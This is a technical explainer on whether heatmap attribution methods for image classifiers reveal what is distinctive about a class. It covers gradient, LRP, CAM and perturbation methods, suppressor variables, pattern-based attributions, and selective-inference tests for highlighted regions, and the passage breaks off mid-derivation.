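# Do the image regions a classifier relies on show what is distinctive about an object class?

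## What a highlighted region is, and three meanings of "distinctive"

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label such as "zebra". An attribution method gives each pixel or region of the photograph a score for its importance to the classifier's output. Software usually displays the scores as a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the photograph. People use heatmaps to debug models and to check medical systems. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) describes users' practical need to know whether a model used meaningful evidence or relied on a background shortcut.

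When a heatmap is brightest on a zebra's flank, many readers conclude that the flank is what makes a zebra a zebra. Whether that follows depends on how the heatmap was made and on what "distinctive" means, and researchers use the word in at least three ways.

### From pixels to class scores

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, three per pixel. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers. Researchers designed most attribution methods for classifiers called convolutional neural networks (CNNs). A CNN slides small arrays of weights, called filters, across the grid. Each filter produces a feature map, a new grid whose values are high wherever the pattern that filter detects occurs. Later layers apply filters to the feature maps of earlier ones, so they detect more complicated patterns. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional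 Networks*, found that the second layer of their network responded to corners and edges, the third to textures such as mesh, and the fourth to dog faces and birds' legs.

The final layer combines all this into one number per class, the class score $S_c$. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_j \exp S_j}$$

Training adjusts the weights until the correct class tends to get the highest probability. The labels identify what is in each picture but not where it is. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, trained a network on 1.2 million images sorted into 1,000 classes, without outlines of the objects. Anything in the image that helps predict the label, including grass, can therefore affect the score. The same holds for vision transformers, a newer design that cuts the image into patches and mixes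 information between them.

### Four families of attribution methods

The simplest heatmap comes from calculus. Simonyan and colleagues took the derivative of the class score with respect to every input number and kept the largest absolute value across the three colour channels $h$ of each pixel:

$$M_{ij} = \max_h \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{ijh}} \right|$$

A high value means that a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot. That isn't quite the same as the pixel having contributed a lot. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-input example: a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the only reason the output is 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a neutral baseline image $x'$, usually black, and adds up the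 gradients on the straight path from there to the real image:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

These values sum to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline, a property called completeness. They also depend on the choice of baseline. With a black baseline, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero for every black pixel. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) shows a black beetle whose centre gets no attribution while bright background pixels do. Similarly, a zebra's perfectly black stripes would score exactly zero, and only its white stripes would get attribution. XRAI avoids this by using a black and a white baseline together.

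Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the score as a quantity to share out. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the classifier's output and pass it back one layer at a time, keeping the total constant. In the basic rule, a neuron $k$ with relevance $R_k$ gives each neuron $i$ below it a share in proportion to what $i$ fed into it:

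$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}} R_k$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and $w_{ik}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $k$. Positive relevance at a pixel counts as evidence for the class, and negative relevance counts as evidence against it.

Class activation mapping (CAM) stops at the last convolutional layer instead of going back to the pixels. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used networks that sum each feature map $f_k$ over all positions and then weight the sums by class. Swapping the order of summation gives each position its own share of the score:

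$$M_c(p) = \sum_k w_k^c\, f_k(p), \qquad S_c = \sum_p M_c(p)$$

Here $p$ is a position in the map and $w_k^c$ is the weight of feature map $k$ for class $c$. The method needs a particular network design. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) extends the idea to other CNNs. It replaces $w_k^c$ with the average gradient of the class score over feature map $k$, and sets negative values of the resulting map to zero. A typical map has only 14 by 14 cells, so on a 224-pixel image each cell covers a block 16 pixels wide, which is too coarse to show narrow stripes. For the class "tiger cat", the map located the cat but did not show why the network chose that variety. The stripes, ears and eyes appeared only after Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the map by a fine-grained gradient map.

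The remaining family of methods alters the image and measures how the classifier's output changes. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face but left a ball visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the top convolutional layer responded most to lettering on the bodywork, but the probability of the correct class fell most when the square covered the wheel. So a strong response inside the network need not have much effect on the classification.

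Mask search replaces the sliding square with an optimisation. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, describe a "deletion game", which seeks the smallest region whose removal makes the score collapse, and a "preservation game", which seeks the smallest region that keeps the score high by itself:

$$m^* = \arg\min_m \; \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 - f_c(\Phi(x_0; m))$$

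The mask $m$ is 1 where a pixel of the image $x_0$ is kept, $\Phi$ is the image after masking, $f_c$ is the classifier's output for the class, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each pixel kept. The two games can give different regions for the same photograph. If either a zebra's head or its flank would be enough for the classifier to recognize it, the preservation game keeps one of them, while the deletion game has to remove both. A later variant, in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019), fixes the mask's area in advance and searches for the mask of that size with the highest score.

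Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method builds in an assumption about what a feature's absence means, what to compare with, or what quantity to conserve. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. No method is reliably the best, either. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, ranked methods on each of eight networks by how often the highest-scoring pixel fell inside a box around the object. The rankings for different networks had an average correlation of 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

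### How a threshold makes a region

A heatmap has a value at every point, so someone must choose a cutoff to get a region. Zhou and colleagues kept everything above 20% of the map's maximum, and Selvaraju and colleagues kept everything above 15%. Simonyan and colleagues instead kept the top 5% of pixels, about 2,500 of the roughly 50,000 in a 224-by-224 image.

Under a fraction-of-maximum rule, one extreme pixel raises the threshold for all the others and can shrink the region to a dot. Under a quantile rule, every image gets a region of the same size, even if its heatmap is nearly flat. Kapishnikov and colleagues show a photograph of two goldfinches in which the top 3% of the area contains one bird and the top 10% contains both, so the answer to whether the second bird mattered depends on the cutoff.

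Some methods produce negative scores and others don't, so Nishankar and colleagues take absolute values before they compare methods. Thresholding a map of absolute values puts pixels that counted against "zebra" in the same region as pixels that counted for it.

The region also does not always match the animal. Simonyan and colleagues warned that their maps might capture only the most discriminative part of an object, and used the thresholded pixels only as a seed for finding the rest by colour. Nishankar and colleagues tested six gradient and CAM methods on 1,000 images and measured the share of attribution that fell inside the object's exact outline. The average share ranged from 0.27 to 0.60 depending on the method and network, against 0.18 for a random map. The maps therefore place more attribution on the object than a random map does, but on average at least 40% still lies outside it.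 That remainder may be error or real use of the surroundings. Sundararajan and colleagues faced the same ambiguity when their method also marked the leaf in a picture of a cabbage butterfly.

### Three questions about a zebra

Picture a zebra on grass beside a white fence. Some region of the photograph is highlighted, and someone calls it distinctive.

They may mean that it stands out from the rest of the picture. This is a matter of brightness, contrast and edges, and nobody needs a classifier or a class label to settle it. Research on salient object detection, which tries to find the thing in a scene that catches the eye, works with this meaning. According to Borji, Cheng and colleagues (2014), in *Salient Object Detection*, the field widely defines saliency as "uniqueness, distinctiveness, or rarity" within a scene. One common recipe divides the image into regions $r_1, \dots, r_N$ and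 scores each by its contrast with the others:

$$s(r_i) = \sum_{j} w_{ij}\, D(r_i, r_j)$$

$D$ is a difference in appearance, such as colour, and the weight $w_{ij}$ accounts for distance and size. The white fence and the stripes both score well here. Borji and colleagues note that methods built on pixels or small patches usually highlight high-contrast edges instead of the object.

Or they may mean that the region carries class information: knowing its content changes the odds that the label is "zebra". Gao and Vasconcelos (2004), in *Discriminant Saliency for Visual Recognition from Cluttered Scenes*, made this the definition of saliency. For them the salient features of a class are the ones that best separate it from the other classes under consideration. They score a feature $X_k$ by its marginal diversity,

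$$md(X_k) = \sum_i P_Y(i)\; KL\big[P_{X_k|Y}(x|i)\,\|\,P_{X_k}(x)\big]$$

where $P_Y(i)$ is the frequency of class $i$ and $KL$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the feature's distribution within one class departs from its distribution overall. The sum is zero when the feature behaves alike in every class, and it equals the mutual information between feature and label.

Unlike rarity, this kind of distinctiveness therefore can't be computed from a single image, and it depends on which classes the object is compared with. Gao and Vasconcelos point out that shape separates a red apple from a red car, while colour and texture separate the same apple from an orange. Likewise, having legs separates a zebra from a goldfish but not from a horse.

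They also tested whether the two kinds of saliency differ in practice by using a simple classifier to detect faces, motorbikes or airplanes from only a histogram of the saliency map's values. For faces, the discriminant maps gave 97% accuracy. Maps from two detectors that ignore the classes gave 77% (local complexity) and 62% (corners), both worse than the 93% from raw pixels. Discriminant maps also did best for motorbikes and airplanes, followed by raw pixels and then the class-blind maps. The comparison somewhat favored the discriminant detector, which had already used class labels to choose its features. Still, the results show that the regions that stand out visually can be poor evidence of which object an image contains.

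The remaining meaning concerns a region's form, which may match an object part or a basis pattern. An object part is something people can name and annotate, such as a head or a hoof. Basis patterns are a small set of components that researchers extract by matrix factorization and whose weighted sums approximate many image regions. A zebra's stripes run across its neck, flank and legs, so a region that covers exactly the stripes could fit a basis pattern well without matching any single part.

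The answers would differ if, for example, the only classes were zebras and horses, fences appeared equally often with both animals, and all the zebras stood on grass while many of the horses stood in stables.

| Region | Stands out in the image? | Carries class information? | Matches a part or pattern? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White fence | Yes | No | No part of the animal; perhaps a pattern of slats |
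| Grass | No | Yes | No part; perhaps a texture pattern |
| Hoof, half hidden in grass | No | Very little | Yes, a part |
| Stripes | Yes | Yes | A pattern that crosses several parts |

Only the stripes are distinctive in the sense most readers have in mind. Finding that the highlighted regions have high contrast doesn't show that they are the stripes rather than the fence, and finding that they carry class information doesn't rule out the grass.

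### What the model uses and what is true of the class

All of these questions are about the region. Whether the classifier relied on it is a separate question, called faithfulness. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right version of Shapley values, a way of dividing credit among inputs, depends on the purpose. Someone auditing a credit model wants to know what that model does, while a biologist wants to know what holds in the data. If a network separated zebras from horses by the grass alone, an attribution true to the model would highlight the grass, not the stripes.

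Early papers did not distinguish between discriminative regions and the regions a network uses. Zhou and colleagues wrote that a class activation map indicates "the discriminative image regions used by the CNN". A region is discriminative if it helps tell one class from another, such as zebras from horses, whether or not the network uses it. A network may ignore some of these regions, and it may also use content that carries no information about the class, such as a suppressor, which helps it cancel noise elsewhere in the image. Yet *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) describes a standing assumption in the field that features marked as important must contain information about the label.

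Even when that assumption holds, the information may belong to the photographs rather than the animal. Clark and colleagues recall a well-known case in which LRP, applied to a classifier that told horses from cars, highlighted a photographer's watermark. The watermark was more common in one class, which makes it a confounder feature, meaning that it was informative in that collection but was not part of any horse. The researchers who found it concluded from the heatmap that the model relied on the watermark. But Clark and colleagues raise the possibility that attribution methods highlight crisp, high-contrast shapes, such as this watermark, regardless of what the model has learned.

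We can't tell from a heatmap alone which of these readings is right. In *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of his textbook on interpretable machine learning, Christoph Molnar shows a photograph of a dog beside a book. A network labelled the photograph "greyhound", but Grad-CAM highlighted only the area of the book. The network may have used the book, or Grad-CAM may have highlighted the wrong region. Molnar notes that there is no ground truth to check the explanation against.

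## Why a classifier can rely on pixels that say nothing about the class

Suppose Grad-CAM was right about Molnar's photograph and the network did use the book to arrive at "greyhound". This would not show that books and greyhounds tend to appear together in the training photographs. A classifier can become more accurate by using pixels that are statistically independent of the label, if those pixels help it cancel noise in other pixels that do carry class information. Statisticians call such inputs suppressor variables, or suppressors. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) traces the idea to work published in 1941.

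### A two-pixel example

Imagine a camera fixed on a stable door, and a classifier that has to tell white horses from black ones using only two pixels:

$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n, \qquad y = s$$

The signal $s$, which is also the label $y$, is $+1$ for a white horse and $-1$ for a black one, and both are equally common. Pixel 1 shows the horse's coat and pixel 2 shows a grey wall. The number $n$ is the light. It changes as clouds pass, shifts both pixels by the same amount, and has nothing to do with which horse is standing there. (The equations go back to a 2014 paper on brain imaging by Stefan Haufe and colleagues. The horses are only an illustration.)

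Pixel 1 alone is an unreliable guide. A reading of 2 could be a white horse in light 1 or a black horse in light 3. If the light follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the sign of $x_1$ gives the right answer 84% of the time. Pixel 2 alone is useless, since the wall looks the same whichever horse is there. But a linear model with weights $w = (1, -1)$ is always right:

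$$f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = (s + n) - n = s$$

Only these weights, or multiples of them, remove the light completely. So the best linear model gives the wall as much weight as the horse, even though $x_2$ is independent of the label.

The wall pixel helps because it becomes informative about the horse's color once we know the coat pixel, $x_1$. If the coat pixel is 2, the horse is white when the wall pixel is 1 and black when it is 3. The coat pixel is a collider, a variable with two independent causes, here the horse and the light. Once we know a collider's value, its causes become informative about each other.

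Suppressors can arise wherever one measurement mixes relevant and irrelevant information. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a blood marker for a disease that is equally common in men and women. If the marker's normal level differs between the sexes, a model can diagnose better by subtracting the sex-specific baseline. A clinician who sees that sex influenced the prediction may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease. For images, *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) suggests that lighting, weather and objects that block the view could act as suppressors.

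A network might use the white fence beside the zebra as a reference for how bright white is in that photograph, even though the fence carries no class information. A heatmap that highlighted the fence would then correctly show what the network relies on, but we would learn nothing about zebras from it.

### Filters and patterns

The weights $(1, -1)$ are a filter that combines the pixels to recover the signal. Noise-cancelling headphones work in a similar way. An outer microphone picks up engine noise, and a circuit subtracts that noise from what reaches the ear. The microphone is essential even though its signal contains none of the music.

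In their 2014 paper, Haufe and colleagues proposed interpreting a different quantity, the pattern, which describes how each input varies with the model's output. To get it, we turn the model around. Instead of predicting the output from the pixels, we predict each pixel from the output:

$$x = a\, f(x) + \varepsilon$$

Least squares gives $a_j = \mathrm{Cov}(x_j, f(x)) / \mathrm{Var}(f(x))$. Since $f(x) = w^\top x$, the covariance of all the pixels with the output is $\Sigma_x w$, where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the pixels. Write $\sigma^2$ for the variance of the light. The variance of $s$ is 1, so pixel 1 has variance $1 + \sigma^2$, pixel 2 has variance $\sigma^2$, and their covariance is also $\sigma^2$, because the light is all they share. Therefore

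$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix} 1+\sigma^2 & \sigma^2 \\ \sigma^2 & \sigma^2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The output has variance 1, so the pattern is $a = (1, 0)$, which means that the coat varies with the output and the wall doesn't. Multiplying the weights by a constant rescales the first entry but leaves the second at zero.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives the weights of linear discriminant analysis as $w = \Sigma_x^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$, where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average inputs of the two classes. Multiplying the weights by $\Sigma_x$ leaves $\mu_+ - \mu_-$, so the pattern is the average image of one class minus the average image of the other.

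The pattern has to depend on the data. Suppose that pixel 2 shows the horse's nameplate instead of the wall, that the stable uses black plates for white horses and white plates for black ones, and that each pixel has independent noise of equal strength. Then $x_1 = s + n_1$ and $x_2 = -s + n_2$. The best weights are again proportional to $(1, -1)$, but now the pattern is too, because both pixels carry class information. The classifier is identical to the earlier one, although pixel 2 is now evidence of the class rather than a way to cancel noise, so no procedure that uses only the classifier can tell the two cases apart. Haufe and colleagues make the same point about simple models in general, including those often called interpretable.

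### The statistical association property

Wilming, Budding and colleagues proposed that an explanation should call a feature important only if the feature depends statistically on the label. The later name for this requirement is the statistical association property. A method that gives feature $x_j$ the importance $e_j$ has the property if

$$e_j \text{ indicates importance} \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \not\perp y$$

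where $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of". In the two-pixel example, the pattern satisfies this and the weights do not.

The property requires every feature that a method marks as important to be informative, but it does not require the method to mark every informative feature. Even a completely blank map would satisfy it. Wilming, Budding and colleagues allowed such omissions deliberately, since a model may use only some of the informative features.

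It also considers one feature at a time, which is a serious restriction for images. Martin and Haufe give an example in which two features each score zero on their own although they matter together. In the simplest such case, the class depends only on whether two pixels match, so neither pixel alone is informative. Zebras come close to this. A pixel on a zebra is black or white, and so is a pixel on a black or a white horse. The animals differ in how neighbouring pixels are arranged.

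Wilming, Budding and colleagues acknowledge the related difficulty that the pixel at a given position may have nearly the same distribution in every class when objects appear anywhere in the frame. For photographs, it therefore makes more sense to ask whether the content of a whole region depends on the label than whether a pixel at fixed coordinates does.

### Which methods mark suppressors

To find out which attribution methods have the property, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out their results on paper for a more general version of the two-pixel problem. Both pixels contain normally distributed noise, with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $c$, and only pixel 1 contains the signal. The best possible classifier is linear, with weights

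$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha\, c\, \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (c\,\sigma_1/\sigma_2)^2}}$$

The horse and wall example is the special case $c = 1$ and $\sigma_1 = \sigma_2$. The classifier uses pixel 2 whenever the noise in the two pixels is correlated, and $w_2$ is zero otherwise.

The suppressor can even get a larger weight than the informative pixel. With $c = -0.8$ and noise variances of 1 and 0.15, the weights are about 0.9 and 0.4, respectively. The suppressor holds only a faint copy of the informative pixel's noise, so the classifier has to amplify it to cancel that noise. Keeping only the highest-scoring pixels therefore doesn't reliably remove suppressors.

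The following table gives the results for $c \neq 0$.

| Method | What it measures | Importance of the suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the output | Not zero |
| Integrated Gradients | Slopes added up from a baseline | Not zero |
| LRP, basic form | Share of the output passed back | Not zero |
| LIME | Weights of a linear model fitted near one input | Not zero |
| SHAP | Shapley values of the output | Not zero |
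| Pixel flipping, permutation importance | Extra error after removing or shuffling a feature | Not zero |
| Partial dependence | Average output at each value of a feature | Not zero |
| Counterfactuals | Smallest change that flips the decision | Not zero |
| Pattern | Covariance of a feature with the output | Zero |
| FIRM, M-plots | Expected output, given a feature's value | Zero |
| PatternNet, PatternAttribution | Patterns passed back through a network | Zero |

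For a white horse at light level 3, the coat pixel is 4, the wall pixel is 3, and the output is 1. The gradient is $(1, -1)$, so a heatmap of its absolute values shows the coat and the wall as equally bright. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives 4 to the coat and $-3$ to the wall, as does the basic rule of LRP. These scores add up to the output, as completeness requires, but most of their magnitude comes from the light.

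Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues attribute the zeros in the table to the use of the training data, in particular the correlations between features. Using the data isn't enough to guarantee a zero, however. In SHAP, an input's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that input becomes known, over all the orders in which the inputs could become known. The interventional version fills in the unknown inputs independently of the known ones. The conditional version fills them in as the data would lead us to expect given the known ones, but even this version credits the suppressor.

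For example, when a white horse is in light $-1$, the coat reads 0 and the wall reads $-1$. If we learn the coat first, the expected output stays at 0, because a reading of 0 fits both horses equally. Learning the wall then raises it to 1. If we learn the wall first, the expected output also stays at 0, and learning the coat raises it to 1. Each pixel therefore gets half the credit. This is a reasonable way to describe what contributed to the answer, but many readers would take the wall's score as a sign that the wall carries information about the class.

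The table leaves out CAM methods because a model with two inputs has no feature maps, but these methods could have the same problem. If one map responded to stripes and light together, and another to light alone, then with the best weights, the light map would correct the stripe map.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues had already tested trained classifiers on artificial images of 8 by 8 pixels. Each image combined a class signal in the upper-left and lower-left corners, a distractor in the upper-left and upper-right corners, and correlated noise everywhere. The distractor's strength varied regardless of class, so the upper-right corner corresponds to the wall. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers, which were nearly perfect at the highest strength. Then they scored how well each heatmap separated the informative pixels from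 the rest. The score is the probability that a random informative pixel ranks above a random uninformative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

LIME and two permutation methods levelled off near 0.6. SHAP and LRP did moderately well, while the pattern, FIRM, PatternNet and PatternAttribution came close to 1 at the highest signal strength. In one example dataset, LRP and the permutation methods gave the upper-right corner, which had no class signal, much more importance than the lower-left corner, which had class signal but no distractor.

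PatternNet and PatternAttribution succeeded, but their heatmaps for single images closely matched their average heatmaps and hardly resembled the images they were supposed to explain. The methods had apparently learned where the signal is located across the whole dataset. That works when the signal is always in the same place, but objects in photographs, such as zebras, can appear anywhere in the image.

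These results prove that many methods can mark suppressors, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary photographs. Haufe and colleagues write that suppressors are widespread in real data, but Wilming, Budding and colleagues consider the practical effect hard to estimate and expect it to vary between fields. Real suppressors will also rarely be completely independent of the label, and Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues concede that it's unclear how much importance a feature should get when it is only weakly related to the label.

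### PatternLocal: patterns for non-linear models

The formula $\Sigma_x w$ needs a single set of weights for the whole model, which a deep network doesn't have. PatternLocal, the method that Gjølbye and colleagues introduced, gets around this by treating the network as roughly linear near one image and converting those local weights into a pattern. It works as follows:

1. Choose the image $x_\star$ to explain and describe it with fewer numbers, for example one number for each superpixel, a patch of similar neighbouring pixels. Call this simplified description $h(x)$.
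2. Fit a linear model to the network's behaviour near $x_\star$. LIME does this by switching random sets of superpixels off, recording the network's output each time, and finding the weights $w$ that best reproduce the outputs. These weights are a filter, and they may include suppressors.
3. Take the training images, describe them in the same simplified form, and give more weight $\Pi$ to those that are similar to $x_\star$.
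4. Compute the local model's output $\tilde{y} = w^\top h(x)$ for each of these images.
5. Measure how each simplified feature varies with that output:

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_\Pi[h(x), \tilde{y}]}{\mathrm{Var}_\Pi[\tilde{y}] + \lambda}$$

The constant $\lambda$ keeps the estimate stable when there are few similar images. Apart from $\lambda$ and the weighting, this is the formula from the two-pixel example. In step 5, Gjølbye and colleagues use the local model's output $\tilde{y}$ instead of the true label, because a map based on the label would explain the task rather than what the network does.

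They illustrate the method with three inputs, $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, where the label is the sign of $s_1 s_2$. The disturbance $d$ contaminates the first two inputs, and $x_3$ is a pure suppressor. The best classifier takes the sign of $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$, in which $d$ cancels. Its local weights differ from point to point but always satisfy $w_1 - w_2 + w_3 = 0$, and $w_3$ is usually not zero. The covariance of $x_3$ with the local output is

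$$\mathrm{Cov}[x_3, \tilde{y}] = \sigma_d^2\,(w_1 - w_2 + w_3) = 0$$

where $\sigma_d^2$ is the variance of $d$. So the pattern gives the suppressor zero, whereas the gradient, LIME and a version of SHAP all give it substantial importance.

This derivation uses the covariances of the whole dataset. If we use only images very close to $x_\star$, the input features vary almost independently, the covariance matrix is nearly a multiple of the identity, and the pattern reduces to the filter. PatternLocal therefore needs a neighbourhood large enough to show which features vary together, but small enough for the linear approximation to hold.

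In tests on XAI-TRIS, a set of artificial images with planted shapes, PatternLocal beat the other attribution methods on the non-linear tasks. But in one setting, where the shapes moved and rotated over correlated noise, simple edge detectors did as well as PatternLocal or better.

PatternLocal's results were weaker on brain scans with artificial lesions. Gjølbye and colleagues measured how far the attribution would have to move to land on the lesions, as a fraction of the largest distance in the image, so lower scores are better. PatternLocal scored 0.166, barely better than LIME at 0.171, while Integrated Gradients (0.101) and an edge detector (0.131) did better. When they kept only attributions above 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1, PatternLocal had the best score, 0.102, and the next best method scored 0.158. But about 83% of PatternLocal's remaining attribution lay outside the lesions,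 compared with 54% for Integrated Gradients, though the latter figure varied greatly from scan to scan.

Gjølbye and colleagues also tuned each method's settings on images for which they knew the right answer, using this same distance as the target. Nobody has the right answers for ordinary photographs, so PatternLocal's advantage might shrink there. The final version of the paper adds a test on brain-wave recordings, where Gjølbye and colleagues report physiologically plausible maps.

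The biggest obstacle to answering the zebra question with PatternLocal is that photographs of zebras aren't aligned. The method compares the same feature across many images. This makes sense for brain scans, where a given position always shows roughly the same anatomy, but in holiday photographs the patch that contains a flank in one image can contain sky in the next. Gjølbye and colleagues warn that the method may therefore fail on natural images.

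### Should an explanation mark a suppressor?

If the goal is to know what a classifier does, the methods in the upper part of the table arguably made no mistake, because the horse classifier does use the wall. Suppose the stable's owner repaints the wall, so that the value of pixel 2 becomes $n + 2$. The output is then $s - 2$, which is negative for both horses, so the classifier labels every horse black. We could have foreseen this error from a heatmap that highlighted the wall, but not from the pattern $(1, 0)$.

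The sensitivity axiom that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed for attribution methods makes this objection precise. It requires a non-zero score for a feature whenever an input and a baseline differ only in that feature and the outputs differ. Changing only the wall changes the output, so the axiom requires a non-zero score for the wall, while the statistical association property requires a score of zero. No method can satisfy both for this classifier, so we have to choose between them according to what we want to find out.

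Chen and colleagues tested this kind of choice for Shapley values, though not for suppressors. With a model of loan defaults, they reset each applicant's features to the average in order of importance. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking, which credits only features that the model uses, than with the conditional ranking. They then simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and found more of the 40 with the conditional ranking. They concluded that being true to the model is best for most uses of explainable AI, because the aim is to explain the model itself.

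Opponents question what "use" means. When a cloud passes, both pixels darken and the horse classifier's output stays the same. The output is statistically independent of the wall, so one could equally say that the classifier uses the wall to cancel out the light. Haufe and colleagues describe a hiring model that gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be discriminating, or it may be subtracting sex-related differences from another input so that they don't affect the result. A regulator can't tell which from an attribution score. Similarly, Clark and colleagues note that if a model uses a watermark only to cancel noise, "correcting" the model could make it less accurate for no benefit.

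Part of the disagreement is about which inputs we should test. Changing the wall pixel while leaving the coat pixel alone produces a combination that no cloud could cause. Sarpong and Commey describe the same dispute over Shapley values, where one group of researchers recommends the interventional version for almost every purpose and another objects that it evaluates the model on inputs that never occur in the data. Which group is right about the wall pixel depends on whether it will ever change independently of the coat pixel, for example because someone repaints the wall.

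Researchers often test a heatmap's faithfulness by removing the highlighted pixels and checking whether accuracy drops. Removing the wall lowers the horse classifier's accuracy from 100% to 84%, so a heatmap that highlights the wall passes. The test can confirm that the classifier relies on a pixel, but not that the pixel carries information about the class.

Even readers who know about suppressors can't pick them out of a heatmap without the training data, because the scores don't distinguish suppressors from informative pixels. So misreadings are only partly the fault of readers who take "important to the classifier" to mean "typical of the class".

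So a developer who wants to remove unused inputs, or predict what will break when conditions change, needs a map that includes suppressors, while a scientist looking for signs of a disease, or anyone who wants to know what distinguishes a zebra, needs one that leaves them out. Wilming, Budding and colleagues accept that a feature's influence on the model is useful for debugging. They suggest combining the two kinds of map by keeping only the features that a conventional method marks and that also depend on the label. For the zebra photograph, this would remove the fence but keep the grass, which carries class information in that collection.

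## Statistical tests of whether the highlighted region differs from the rest of the image

We need many labelled images to find out which highlighted features depend on the label. Researchers at Nagoya University, the Japanese institute RIKEN and elsewhere have studied a simpler question that needs only one image: does the highlighted region differ from its surroundings, or could noise alone have produced the apparent difference?

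The question arises because most thresholds return a region for every image, even one of pure noise.

### Why an ordinary significance test fails

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, for example that the highlighted region and the rest of the image have the same true average brightness. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Researchers often reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05. If the null hypothesis is true, they should then reject it only 5% of the time.

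This only works if they chose the region without looking at the pixels. Take 100 pixels of pure noise, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and mark the 10 brightest. The marked pixels will average about 1.75 and the other 90 about −0.20, a difference of about 1.95. If we had picked the ten pixels in advance, the standard error of that difference would be

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{10} + \tfrac{1}{90}} = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

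so the difference is about 5.9 standard errors ($z \approx 5.9$). The corresponding p-value, called the naive p-value because it ignores how we chose the pixels, is about 5 in a billion. But there is nothing in the image, and almost any other image of pure noise would give a similar result.

Attribution methods calculate their scores from the same pixel values that the test then uses, although they don't simply mark the brightest pixels. Statisticians call this reuse of data double dipping. If noise makes one patch look a little like a tumour, it can both attract the highlight and increase the measured difference.

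Comparing the region with a second image doesn't solve the problem. If we compare our ten brightest pixels with the same ten positions in another image of pure noise, the expected difference is about 1.75 with a standard error of 0.45. That still gives a $z$ of 3.9 and a naive p-value below 0.0001.

*si4onnx* (Katsuoka, Shiraishi et al., 2025) explains why the usual remedies don't help much either. One remedy is to choose the region using half of the data and test it on the other half, but here the data consist of one image. Another is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of regions the model could have chosen. An image with $n$ pixels has $2^n$ possible regions, so even for a 16-by-16 image, the naive p-value would have to be below about $4 \times 10^{-79}$, which requires a $z$ of about 19.

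A permutation test shuffles the pixels many times and runs the model on each shuffled image to measure how large a difference between the highlighted region and the rest arises by chance. But a few very bright pixels can cause a highlight wherever they land, so the differences in shuffled images may not match those in pure noise. Shuffling also destroys any correlation between neighbouring pixels.

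### Selective inference

Selective inference corrects for using the same image both to choose the region and to test it. It compares the observed difference only with differences from images in which the model would have highlighted exactly the same region. Statisticians first developed the approach for linear models, where an algorithm picks the variables that researchers then test.

Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer*, set up the test as follows. The image $X$ consists of true brightness values $\mu$, which can be anything, plus normally distributed noise with a known covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

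$$X = \mu + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$$

The null hypothesis is that the true brightness has the same average in the highlighted region $\mathcal{M}$ as in the rest of the image, $\mathcal{M}^c$:

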